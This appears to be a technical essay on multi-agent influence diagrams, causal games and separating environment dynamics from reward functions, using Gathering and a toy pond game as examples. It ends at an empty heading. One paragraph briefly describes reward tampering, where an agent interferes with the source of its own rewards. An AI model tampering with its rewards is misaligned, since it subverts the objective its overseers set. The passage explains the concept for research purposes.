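# Multi-agent influence diagrams and the question of whether environment or objective shapes agent behaviour

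## The question and the ideas needed to state it

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph of a game. It has a node for each chance event, each decision an agent makes and each payoff an agent receives, and its arrows show which of these depend on which. Computer scientists devised these graphs to work out how rational players would act. If the arrows also represent causes, the graphs help determine whether the environment or the agents' training objectives led several learning agents to cooperate, fight or exploit each other.

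### Two explanations of one fight

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents on a game called Gathering, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still uses as a test. Two players move about a grid and collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a set delay. Players can also fire a beam at each other. Hits earn no points, but two of them put the other player out of the game for a time. The experimenters varied the regrowth delay and the length of the time-out, trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting, and counted how often they fired. The agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or time-outs were long, and fired less when apples were plentiful or time-outs were short.

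These results can be explained in two ways. One explanation is scarcity, because the fighting varied with the supply of apples while the reward function, which scores outcomes for an agent in training, was the same in every setting. The other is selfish rewards. Each agent scored only the apples it took itself, so it could score more when its rival was absent. If the designers had scored both agents on their joint harvest, knocking out the other collector would have gained an agent little or nothing.

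Environment and objective can each plausibly explain agent behaviour, and newer experiments complicate the question. In *The Energy Society* (2026), where agents earn energy by doing jobs, halving the number of jobs did not make the smaller agents any less efficient when they competed. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) found that agents free to act selfishly exploited prosocial ones and gathered more, which is consistent with the view that rewards shape behaviour. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) suggests a third factor, the distribution of power. Four language-model agents with equal power kept a shared pool near its capacity, while unequal power led to earlier and more frequent collapse.

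More data of this sort would not end the argument, because the two people have different changes in mind. One imagines apples that grow faster under the same rewards, while the other imagines a joint reward with the same apple growth. Either change may well have stopped the fighting, in which case there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between the apple supply and the rewards.

The size of each effect also depends on what stays fixed. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, Leibo and colleagues found that even their most far-sighted selfish agents did not learn to fight. Switching to joint rewards would change almost nothing on that map, but could change a great deal on a barren one.

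The effect of the same change in the environment can also depend on which agents are able to adapt to it. Suppose two agents learned to shoot on a map with few apples and are then moved to one with plenty. If their training is over, they may go on shooting. If both continue training, they can learn to leave each other in peace. If only one continues, it has to cope with a partner that still shoots. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) explain more generally that only agents that choose their policies after they know of an intervention can respond to it.

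An answerable question would therefore be something like "How much would the firing rate fall if the regrowth delay dropped from one stated value to another, the rewards stayed selfish and both agents trained again from scratch?" Leibo and colleagues measured something close to this. The effect of the rewards needs a separate question.

### Agents, rewards and dynamics

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes something, acts and receives a number called its reward. Over many rounds, training shifts the agent towards actions that bring more reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

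With several agents the usual model is a Markov game. In the two-player form that Leibo and colleagues use, a state $s$ describes the whole situation at one moment, such as where the players stand and which apples are ripe. Player $i$ sees only part of it, an observation $o_i$, and draws an action $a_i$ from its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and both actions. A reward function $r_i(s, a_1, a_2)$ gives player $i$ its score for the step. Player $i$'s long-run payoff, starting from state $s_0$, is

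$$V_i(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \cdots\right]$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the player's reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the value of 0.99 that Leibo and colleagues used by default, a point earned a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today. This matters in Gathering because shooting pays only later, through apples that the absent rival does not take.

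"Dynamics" means the transition function. "Environment" is ambiguous because it can also include the other agents. In the Gathering experiments, each agent learned as though the other were part of its environment, which makes the rules seem to change as the other agent learns. It is clearer to use "environment" only for the dynamics and to call the other agents co-players.

### Causes and interventions

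A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. An intervention sets a variable from outside, whatever would normally have determined it. The notation is $do(X = x)$. To represent it in the graph, one cuts every arrow that points into $X$, writes in the value $x$, and leaves the rest of the graph to run as before. The average causal effect of moving $X$ from 0 to 1 on an outcome $Y$ is then

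$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=0)].$$

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe the difference between $P(y \mid x)$ and $P(y \mid do(x))$ as one between seeing and doing. They add a further level, imagining, for what would have happened had someone acted otherwise. The two probabilities can differ considerably. Leibo and colleagues found that larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in the game Gathering. Suppose a laboratory keeps a log of Gathering runs, half with large networks and half with small ones, and that the staff sent 80% of the large-network agents to a scarce map and 80% of the small-network agents to a plentiful one. The firing rates below are invented.

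| | Scarce apples | Plentiful apples |
|---|---|---|
| Large network | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Small network | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In the log, the average firing rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 in the scarce runs and 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14 in the plentiful runs. Part of this 0.42 gap is due to the large networks, most of which were on the scarce map. If the staff sent every agent to the scarce map, half would have large networks and the average would be 0.5. If they sent every agent to the plentiful map, the average would be 0.2, so the average causal effect of scarcity is 0.3.

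### Best responses and equilibria

An ordinary causal graph does not represent an agent choosing its policy based on what it expects others to do. Game theory describes such choices using best responses and Nash equilibria. A policy is a best response to the co-players' policies if no other policy would earn the agent a higher expected payoff against them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest.

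In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both score 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector scores 4 and the cooperator 0. Defecting is always the best response because it scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would score more if both cooperated. Leibo and colleagues found the same structure in Gathering by playing trained peaceful and aggressive policies against each other and entering the resulting rewards in two-by-two tables. Most of the tables that posed a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

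Some games have more than one equilibrium. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives the example of a defender who threatens to retaliate against an attack. In one equilibrium the defender means the threat and the adversary holds back, while in another the defender is bluffing and the adversary attacks. The definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one rather than the other, and it does not imply that agents who learn by trial and error will reach any equilibrium.

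### The diagram itself

An influence diagram has three types of node. Chance nodes, drawn as circles or ovals, represent variables that no agent chooses. Each has a table of probabilities that depend on its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). Decision nodes, drawn as squares or rectangles, represent choices and have no table, because the agent has yet to supply one. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, represent payoffs, which the values of their parents determine exactly. A MAID uses the same types and labels each decision node and utility node with the agent it belongs to.

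An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node depends on its parent. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the parent's value when it chooses. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, draw these information arrows as dotted lines to distinguish them from dependence arrows. If a variable has no arrow into a decision node, the agent does not know its value when it chooses.

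*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses a job market as its running example. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal chances in the paper's worked figures, and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees the worker's education but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. The job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard-working person's payoff by 1 and a lazy person's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. The diagram has one chance node (temperament), two decision nodes and two utility nodes. Arrows run from temperament to the worker's decision and from the worker's decision to the firm's decision, but not from temperament to the firm's decision.

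A decision rule $\pi_D$ assigns probabilities to the actions at decision $D$ for every combination of values that its parents can take. An agent's policy consists of its decision rules, and the policies of all agents together form a policy profile $\pi$. Once every decision node has a rule, it works just like a chance node, and the diagram becomes a Bayesian network, a graph that breaks one large probability distribution into small conditional ones. Its joint distribution over the chance variables $x$, decisions $d$ and utilities $u$ is

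$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(x, d, u) = \prod_{V \in X \cup U} \Pr(v \mid pa_V) \times \prod_{D} \pi_D(d \mid pa_D)$$

where $pa_V$ stands for the values of $V$'s parents. The factors written $\Pr$ come with the game, and the factors written $\pi_D$ come from the agents. An agent's expected utility is the sum of the expected values of its utility nodes under this distribution.

One of the job market's equilibria illustrates the formula. Lazy workers never attend university, and hard-working ones attend with probability 1/2. The firm hires every graduate and hires non-graduates with probability 4/5. A hard-working worker graduates and gets a job with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4, for a payoff of 4. A hard-working non-graduate gets a job with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 4/5 = 1/5, and a lazy one with probability 1/2 × 1 × 4/5 = 2/5, each for a payoff of 5. Workers without a job receive 0. The worker's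 expected utility is therefore 1/4 × 4 + 1/5 × 5 + 2/5 × 5 = 4.

Nobody can do better by deviating. A hard-working person expects a payoff of 4 with or without a degree, a lazy one would get 3 instead of 4 by going to university, and the firm loses 1/3 on average whether it hires a non-graduate or not.

A Markov game can also be drawn as a multi-agent influence diagram, with new nodes for each time step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe multi-agent training set-ups this way in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using chance nodes for states and information, decision nodes for the agents' choices and utility nodes for their objectives.

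### From decision analysis to causal games

Influence diagrams began as a tool for a single decision-maker, in work by Miller and colleagues (1976) and Howard and Matheson (1984). Koller and Milch extended them to several agents in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001; journal version 2003), aiming to compute equilibria faster. In their example of landowners building along a new road, the diagram grows in proportion to the number of owners, while the game tree grows exponentially. Other researchers, following a proposal by Heckerman and Shachter, gave the arrows of single-agent diagrams a causal meaning. The resulting causal influence diagrams have been used to study what incentives an AI system's objective creates. Hammond and colleagues combined the multi-agent and causal approaches in the causal game in 2023, and in 2024 Mishra and colleagues extended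 the theory to interventions that only some of the agents know about. The formalism is still changing. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) restates a version of it alongside related decision models, and *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) makes a rule for selecting among equilibria part of the game's definition.

### Why probabilities are not enough

Reading the arrows as causal is an extra assumption. The calculation above assumed that network size was set first and influenced which map an agent went to. Suppose instead that the staff chose the map first and then gave most agents on scarce maps a large network. The arrow between map and network would be reversed, but every probability in the log would stay the same, and as a purely probabilistic diagram the reversed graph would be equally correct. However, sending an agent to the scarce map would now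 also make it more likely to get a large network, so the average causal effect of scarcity would be 0.42 rather than 0.3. More runs from the same log could not distinguish the two cases. That requires knowing how the staff made the assignments, or changing the map and observing the result.

This problem affects a plain MAID only partly. Hammond and colleagues point out that a MAID already treats decisions much like interventions, but the paths among its other nodes need not follow cause and effect. The supply of apples is one of those other nodes, so finding the effect of scarcity requires a stronger model, the causal game. A causal game is a MAID that becomes a causal network whatever decision rules the agents adopt. In a causal network, cutting arrows gives the right answer for every intervention.

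The arrows in the job market game are causal, but observing a choice still differs from forcing it. In the equilibrium above, everyone at university is hard-working, so a worker observed there has an expected utility of 4. If an outsider sends every worker to university and the firm keeps its decision rule, half of the graduates are lazy and the expected utility drops to 3.5. This intervention changes a choice, but changing a reward function or the dynamics is harder to draw. An intervention needs its own node to act on, and a plain causal game keeps both the reward function and the dynamics inside the tables attached to its nodes.

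## A diagram with separate nodes for rewards, dynamics and policies

Hammond and colleagues give every table and every decision rule its own node, so that the reward functions and the dynamics are open to intervention. They then add arrows showing what each agent's choice of policy responds to, which completes the mechanised diagram.

### The pond game

Two agents, A and B, harvest fish from a shared pond. Each decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain itself or grab. The pond is in one of two environments, E1 or E2, and the environment determines how many fish each agent gets for each pair of choices.

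| Choices | Harvests in E1 (A, B) | Harvests in E2 (A, B) | Sum in E1 | Sum in E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Only A grabs | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Only B grabs | 0, 4 | 0, 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Both grab | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |

B's reward is always its own harvest. A's reward is either its own harvest (the selfish reward) or the sum of the two harvests (the team reward). The outcome of interest is the expected number of agents who grab, which equals the probability that A grabs plus the probability that B grabs.

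With two selfish agents, E1 is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because grabbing brings an agent one extra fish whatever the other does. In E2, grabbing brings an agent one extra fish if the other also grabs, but one fewer if the other restrains itself.

### From the game to its ordinary nodes

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn any game with a payoff table into a MAID. Each agent gets one decision node and one utility node, and an arrow runs from every decision node to every utility node. The pond game would have four nodes and four arrows.

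That diagram would be correct, but it would not separate the environment from the objective. The table of A's utility node would map choices directly to rewards, so it would combine the harvests with A's reward function. Moving from E1 to E2 would change this table, and so would switching A from the selfish to the team reward.

The remedy is to add a chance node for the harvest between the choices and the rewards. The pond game then has five nodes:

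- $D_A$ and $D_B$, the two decisions
- $H$, the pair of harvests
- $U_A$ and $U_B$, the two rewards

Arrows run from $D_A$ and $D_B$ to $H$, and from $H$ to $U_A$ and $U_B$. No arrow enters a decision node, because neither agent observes anything before it chooses.

### Adding the mechanism nodes

Each chance or utility node $V$ gets an extra parent $\Theta_V$, called a parameter node, whose value is the whole table of $V$. Each decision node gets an extra parent whose value is the decision rule used at that node. In the pond game each agent has only one decision, so its decision rule is its entire policy.

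| Ordinary node | Mechanism node | Value of the mechanism node |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ | $\Theta_H$ | The dynamics, E1 or E2 |
| $U_A$ | $\Theta_{U_A}$ | A's reward function, selfish or team |
| $U_B$ | $\Theta_{U_B}$ | B's reward function, selfish |
| $D_A$ | $\Pi_A$ | A's policy |
| $D_B$ | $\Pi_B$ | B's policy |

With lower-case letters for the values of the nodes, the probability of any particular course of the game is

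$$\Pr(d_A, d_B, h, u_A, u_B \mid \theta, \pi) = \pi_A(d_A)\,\pi_B(d_B)\,\Pr(h \mid d_A, d_B; \theta_H)\,\Pr(u_A \mid h; \theta_{U_A})\,\Pr(u_B \mid h; \theta_{U_B}).$$

Each ordinary node has one factor, which depends on one mechanism node. Once all five mechanism nodes have values, the probabilities are the same as in the original diagram, but we can now intervene on each mechanism node separately. Changing the environment is $do(\Theta_H = \text{E2})$, and changing A's objective is $do(\Theta_{U_A} = \text{team})$.

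People use the word "reward" both for $U_A$, the number A receives, and for $\Theta_{U_A}$, the reward function that assigns a number to every possible harvest. If only A grabs in E1, its own harvest is 4 and B's is 0, so A receives 4 under either function. We therefore can't tell from that number alone which function A has. Changing $\Theta_{U_A}$ changes what A tries to maximise, whereas setting $U_A$ to some value would change nobody's behaviour, because no arrow leaves $U_A$.

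Research on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the source of its own rewards, depends on this distinction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has separate symbols for the reward at time $t$, the parameter of the reward function and the parameter of the transition function. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, relates the reward to the reward function's parameter by the formula $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R)$. It also distinguishes the implemented reward function, which the program computes, from the one the designers intended. In its example, an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses reward for pushing rocks there, but it can also change the implemented function.

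In the pond game, $\Theta_{U_A}$ is always the implemented reward function, and A cannot tamper with it because no arrow leads into a parameter node. To represent tampering, the diagram would need an ordinary node for the changeable part of the reward function, which A's actions could then affect.

Some researchers don't use utility nodes. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) defines utilities as functions of other nodes, on the grounds that the harvest is the payoff rather than a cause of it. The calculations in the pond game are the same either way, because the harvest fully determines each reward and the rewards affect nothing else.

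### How policies respond to the other mechanisms

Causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. For example, a new thermostat does not change how fast heat escapes through the windows. Hammond and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in games, because agents take the other mechanisms into account when they choose their policies. If the pond changes from E1 to E2, an agent that knows about the change may adopt a different policy.

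A mechanised diagram can therefore have arrows from any mechanism node into the policy nodes. Each policy node also has a rationality relation. For every combination of values of the node's parents, the relation lists the decision rules the agent might adopt. The list must contain at least one rule, and it may contain several because an agent can be indifferent between them.

The usual choice is the best-response relation. For agent A in the pond game, it is

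$$\pi_A \in r_A(\theta_H, \theta_{U_A}, \pi_B) \iff \pi_A \in \arg\max_{\hat\pi_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat\pi_A, \pi_B)}[U_A].$$

In words, A may adopt any policy that maximises its expected reward, given the dynamics, its reward function and B's policy. Let $p$ be the probability that B restrains itself. In E2, a selfish A expects $3p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 2p$ from grabbing and $4p$ from restraint, so grabbing gains it $1 - 2p$. The same calculation for the other cases gives A's expected gain from grabbing rather than restraining itself:

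| A's reward function | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $1$ | $1 - 2p$ |
| Team | $-2$ | $-1 - 4p$ |

A grabs if the gain is positive and restrains itself if the gain is negative. If the gain is zero, every policy is a best response. With the selfish reward, A therefore always grabs in E1, but in E2 it grabs only if it expects B to grab more than half the time. With the team reward, A restrains itself in both environments, whatever B does. B is always selfish, so the first row also applies to B, where $p$ is now the probability that A restrains itself.

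A rational outcome is a policy profile that satisfies every agent's relation. If every agent has a single decision and a best-response relation, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria. With two selfish agents in E1, the only rational outcome is that both grab, so the expected number of grabbers is 2. In E2, the same two agents have several equilibria.

Hammond and colleagues mention other possible relations, for agents that act at random and for agents that accept any policy whose expected payoff is within some margin $\epsilon$ of the best. In E1, a selfish A that grabs with probability $g$ falls short of the best payoff by $1 - g$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, A might adopt any policy that grabs at least half the time. A learning rule can also replace best response, and can have its own node.

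A rationality relation predicts very little without a specified reward function. Under a constant reward, every policy is a best response. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* notes that every ordinary node therefore counts as a best-responding agent if constant utility functions are allowed.

### Which arrows the diagram needs

Each of the two policy nodes could depend on any of the four other mechanism nodes, which makes eight possible arrows, but some are unnecessary. A mechanism node is relevant to a policy node if changing it, with the others held fixed, can change the set of decision rules that the relation allows.

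For best responses, one can find the relevant nodes from the graph alone. Suppose an agent is choosing a rule $\hat\pi_D$ for decision $D$, and $U$ is one of its utility nodes downstream of $D$. The expected value of $U$ is

$$\sum_{u,\, d,\, pa_D} u \cdot \Pr(u \mid d, pa_D) \cdot \hat\pi_D(d \mid pa_D) \cdot \Pr(pa_D).$$

The agent controls only $\hat\pi_D$. Any other mechanism can affect the best choice only by changing how the payoff depends on the action and on what the agent observes, $\Pr(u \mid d, pa_D)$, or how often the agent observes each thing, $\Pr(pa_D)$.

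Hammond and colleagues turn this into a test. First, remove all arrows between mechanism nodes, so that each one points only to its own ordinary node. Provided that agent $i$ has a utility node downstream of $D$, a mechanism node $M_V$ is relevant to the decision rule for $D$ if and only if

$$M_V \not\perp U^i \cap \mathrm{Desc}_D \mid D, Pa_D \qquad \text{or} \qquad M_V \not\perp Pa_D.$$

$U^i \cap \mathrm{Desc}_D$ is the set of agent $i$'s utility nodes downstream of $D$, and $\not\perp$ means that an open path connects the two sides. The nodes after the vertical bar are taken as known. A path is open unless a node on it blocks it. A node where two arrows of the path meet head to head blocks the path unless that node, or one downstream of it, is known. Any other node on the path blocks it only if that node is known.

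In the pond game, $D_A$ has no parents, so only the first condition can apply to A's policy.

| Mechanism node | Path to A's reward | Relevant to A's policy? |
|---|---|---|
| $\Theta_{U_A}$ | $\Theta_{U_A} \to U_A$ | Yes |
| $\Theta_H$ | $\Theta_H \to H \to U_A$ | Yes |
| $\Pi_B$ | $\Pi_B \to D_B \to H \to U_A$ | Yes |
| $\Theta_{U_B}$ | $\Theta_{U_B} \to U_B \leftarrow H \to U_A$ | No, because $U_B$ blocks the path |

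The results for B are the same with the agents swapped, so six of the eight arrows remain. The dynamics node points to both policies, each reward function points to its own agent's policy, and the two policies point to each other.

B's reward function can affect A's policy only by changing B's policy, because the only route between them is $\Theta_{U_B} \to \Pi_B \to \Pi_A$. If someone rewrote B's reward function and B went on acting as before, A's best responses would stay the same.

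This conclusion depends on the game and on the relation. If the agents played several rounds and A could see B's past rewards, B's reward function would affect what A observes, so the second condition would add a direct arrow. The arrow would also be necessary if A tried to predict B's policy from B's reward function instead of responding to B's actual policy.

Hammond and colleagues' job market game illustrates parts of the test that the pond game does not use. The path from the worker's policy to education, back to temperament and on to the firm's payoff has two arrows meeting at education. Since the firm knows the worker's education, the path is open. This makes sense, because how much a degree reveals about temperament depends on which workers go to university.

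The second condition makes the distribution of temperaments relevant to the worker's policy, even though workers know their own temperament. If there were no lazy workers, a policy that sent lazy workers to university could still be a best response, because that part of it would never be used. Once some workers are lazy, the same policy can lose money. The arrow from the distribution to the policy disappears under a stricter relation that requires good choices even in situations that never occur.

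Fox (2024) proves in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* that if the test rules an arrow out, no tables on that graph could make the arrow matter, and that if the test keeps an arrow, some tables make it matter. But the game at hand may not have those tables. In E1, for instance, grabbing gains a selfish A exactly one fish whatever B's policy is, so the arrow from $\Pi_B$ to $\Pi_A$ has no effect. In E2, B's policy can reverse A's choice. Calculating the size of an influence therefore requires the numbers in the tables as well as the graph.

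The two arrows between the policies form a cycle. Ordinary nodes cannot form cycles, but this cycle only means that each policy has to be a best response to the other. Liu and colleagues use such cycles to predict when training will be difficult. They argue that agents that learn independently are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium if their policies depend on each other.

One solution is to train those policies together. Liu and colleagues instead propose guiding a single agent in a way that removes the cycle. In a cooperative navigation game, independent learners with this guidance completed the task about as well as agents trained by a centralised method. This fits the prediction, but the guided agent pursued an additional goal, so removing the cycle may not fully explain the result.

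### Games with many time steps

The pond game lasts one round, while games like Gathering last many steps. Fox and colleagues draw a Markov game as a mechanised diagram by copying the ordinary nodes for every time step. Step $t$ has a state node $S_t$, plus a decision node $D_{i,t}$ and a reward node $U_{i,t}$ for each agent $i$. Arrows run from the state to every decision, and from the state and all the decisions to each reward and to the next state, $S_{t+1}$. If agents see only part of the state, as in Gathering, observation nodes go between the state and the decisions.

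The mechanism nodes are not copied. A single dynamics node $\Theta_S$ points to every state after the first. Each agent has one reward-function node, which points to all of its rewards, and one policy node, which points to all of its decisions. Over $T$ steps, the joint distribution is

$$\Pr(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, d_t; \theta_S) \prod_i \pi_i(d_{i,t} \mid s_t) \, \Pr(u_{i,t} \mid s_t, d_t; \theta_{U_i}) \right]$$

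where $d_t$ stands for all the agents' actions at step $t$. The same $\theta_S$, $\theta_{U_i}$ and $\pi_i$ appear at every step. Each arrow from a mechanism node represents a separate random draw from the same distribution, so an agent that shoots with probability 0.3 in some state draws afresh each time it is in that state.

The diagram for a game with two agents and 100 steps has 101 states, 200 decisions and 200 rewards, or 501 ordinary nodes. It has only six mechanism nodes: the dynamics, the starting-state distribution, two reward functions and two policies. Changing the apples' regrowth delay in Gathering is a single intervention on $\Theta_S$, although it affects every step of the game.

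The standard form of a Markov game can hide the distinction that the harvest node showed. Each reward depends directly on the state and the actions, so an unrolled pond game would again combine the harvests with the reward function. Adding a harvest node at every step would keep them separate.

Sharing a policy node also restricts what an agent can do, because it has to follow the same decision rule at every step. Fox and colleagues call such an agent absent-minded, after a well-known puzzle about a driver who passes two identical exits and cannot remember whether the first is already behind. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4 and driving past both is worth 1. With a separate rule for each exit, the driver would take the second and get 4. With one shared rule that takes an exit with probability $x$, the expected payoff is

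$$4x(1-x) + (1-x)^2,$$

which is highest at $x = 1/3$, where it equals 4/3. A rule with no randomness would earn at most 1.

In games with several players, this restriction can mean that no equilibrium exists. Fox and colleagues construct a coin-matching game in which one absent-minded player is enough to rule out an equilibrium. They add that Markov games with no final step may also lack an equilibrium if every agent must use one unchanging policy based only on the current state. An equilibrium exists if agents can use a different rule at each step. In a game without an equilibrium, the best-response relations have no rational outcome, so they cannot be used to determine the effect of an intervention.

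### What the drawing assumes

Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the value of every parameter node. In the pond game, both agents would know whether they are in E1 or E2 and what each agent is rewarded for. The best-response relation also lets each agent respond to the other's actual policy.

Learning agents usually start with none of this knowledge. The agents in Gathering had to discover the effects of their actions by trial and error. For them, an arrow from the dynamics to a policy stands for a training run, in which the dynamics shape the agent's experience and the experience shapes its policy. The best-response relation is then only a hypothesis about where training ends up.

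The diagram also has only one dynamics node, to which both agents respond, so it cannot represent an agent that is mistaken about the game. Suppose the pond is in E1, but B believes that it is in E2 and that A will restrain itself. B may then restrain itself while a selfish A grabs, which is not an equilibrium in either environment. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, extend the diagrams to agents that hold different beliefs about the game and about each other's beliefs. Their example is an AI agent undergoing an evaluation. They can still apply the usual equilibrium concepts in their model, but consider these often unrealistic when agents disagree about the game, so they propose a concept based on repeated best-response reasoning instead.

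Whoever draws the diagram also has to know which nodes and arrows to include. This is easy for the pond game, whose rules fit in a small table, but Liu and colleagues list it as a limitation of their method because the structure of a realistic environment can be hard to specify in advance. Mistakes can change the conclusions. If B could in fact see A's choice before acting, the diagram would need an arrow from $D_A$ to $D_B$, and B's policy could specify a different response to each of A's choices.

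Since no arrows lead into the parameter nodes, the diagram lets one change the dynamics and the reward functions separately. Developers who move their agents to a new environment often adjust the rewards at the same time. In the diagram these are two interventions, and comparing behaviour before and after the move would measure their combined effect.

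## Where the environment ends and the objective begins

The mechanised diagram has one node for the dynamics and one for each agent's reward function, but the modeller has to decide what belongs in each. In the pond game, the fish belong to the dynamics and the scoring to the reward functions. Other researchers divide them differently. Bareinboim and colleagues treat rewards as outputs of the environment's mechanisms, and *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) includes the reward function in the environment dynamics. Agreeing on terminology would remove only part of the difficulty.

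### Co-players as part of the environment

Take agent A in a two-player Markov game. A controls only its own action, so its chance of reaching a next state $s'$ is the true probability averaged over B's choices:

$$P_A(s' \mid s, a_A) = \sum_{a_B} \pi_B(a_B \mid s)\, \Pr(s' \mid s, a_A, a_B; \theta_S).$$

$P_A$ gives A's effective transition probabilities. With more co-players, the product of their policies replaces $\pi_B$. While B's policy stays fixed, A has an ordinary single-agent problem with $P_A$ as its dynamics.

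The formula contains B's policy, which depends on B's reward function. In the pond game, the harvest serves as the next state. In E1, a selfish B always grabs, so A catches 0 fish if it restrains itself and 1 if it grabs. If B has the team reward instead, it always restrains itself, and A catches 3 or 4. The dynamics node is E1 in both cases, but if A records only its own choices and catches, it can't tell B's new reward function from a better-stocked pond.

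If B is still learning, $P_A$ changes along with $\pi_B$. Proofs that a single learner will find its optimal policy then no longer apply, as Devlin and Kudenko point out in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011). Even if B's policy is fixed, it can complicate the average. If the agents play the pond game repeatedly and B copies A's previous choice, the formula works only if the state includes that choice.

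On this wide reading, each agent has its own environment. B's reward function is part of B's objective, but it also helps determine A's environment. A study that attributed some of the behaviour to "the environment" and the rest to "the objectives" would therefore count B's reward function under both. The narrow reading, in which only $\theta_S$ is the environment, avoids this.

### Discounting and the chance of termination

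Keeping co-players out of the environment does not settle where every incentive belongs. The discount factor $\gamma$ looks like part of an agent's objective because it sets how much the agent values later rewards. But suppose that the agent values all rewards equally, and that after every step the game continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise ends. The reward at step $t$ then arrives only if the game lasts that long. If $N$ is the number of steps and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ when the game is still running, the expected total is

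$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Pr(N > t)\, \mathbb{E}[r_t] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[r_t],$$

which is the discounted payoff. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a single agent the same incentives as a 1% chance of termination at every step.

For games, the termination version came first. Lloyd Shapley, who introduced stochastic games (also called Markov games), required play to end with probability 1, according to *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* show why this keeps payoffs finite. If play ends at each step with probability at least $s$ and no payoff exceeds $M$, the expected total is at most $M/s$. Discounting gives the same bound with $1-\gamma$ in place of $s$.

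A constant discount factor is exactly equivalent to a random ending only if the chance of ending is the same at every step, whatever the agents do. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) covers other random lengths by weighting each step's reward by the probability that the game reaches that step. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), the chance of termination rises with the accumulated cost of the agent's actions, so the equivalent discount factor varies with that cost. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) gives each transition between states its own discount, which can handle such cases.

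Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish discount factors that belong to the environment from artificial ones. If engine failure or a person with an off switch may stop a robot at any moment, $\gamma$ describes a fact about the world. In many other tasks the designer picks a value, and the reason may be unrelated to the goal. For example, *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) notes that deep reinforcement learning is often more stable with a lower discount factor, even when the task calls for no discounting. In that case $\gamma$ is arguably a setting of the learning rule.

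An artificial discount can still change what the agent learns to do. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that earn a reward only for meeting a goal. If every episode has the same length and gives the reward at the end, discounting shrinks all scores by the same factor and doesn't change how policies rank. If episodes stop at success, discounting favours policies that succeed sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that succeeds at step 10 with probability 0.8 scores about 0.72, while one that succeeds at step 100 with probability 0.9 scores about 0.33.

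With several agents, discounting and termination also differ in which policies respond to them. Agent A's discount factor belongs in A's reward-function node, to which only A's policy responds directly, while a chance of termination belongs in the dynamics, to which every agent's policy can respond. Termination also changes the record of play, even if the policies stay the same. Suppose an agent in Gathering fires on one step in ten. Over 1,000 steps it fires 100 times on average, whatever its discount factor. If each step instead has a 1% chance of being the last, a game lasts 100 steps on average and the agent fires 10 times on average.

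### A fine or lost fish

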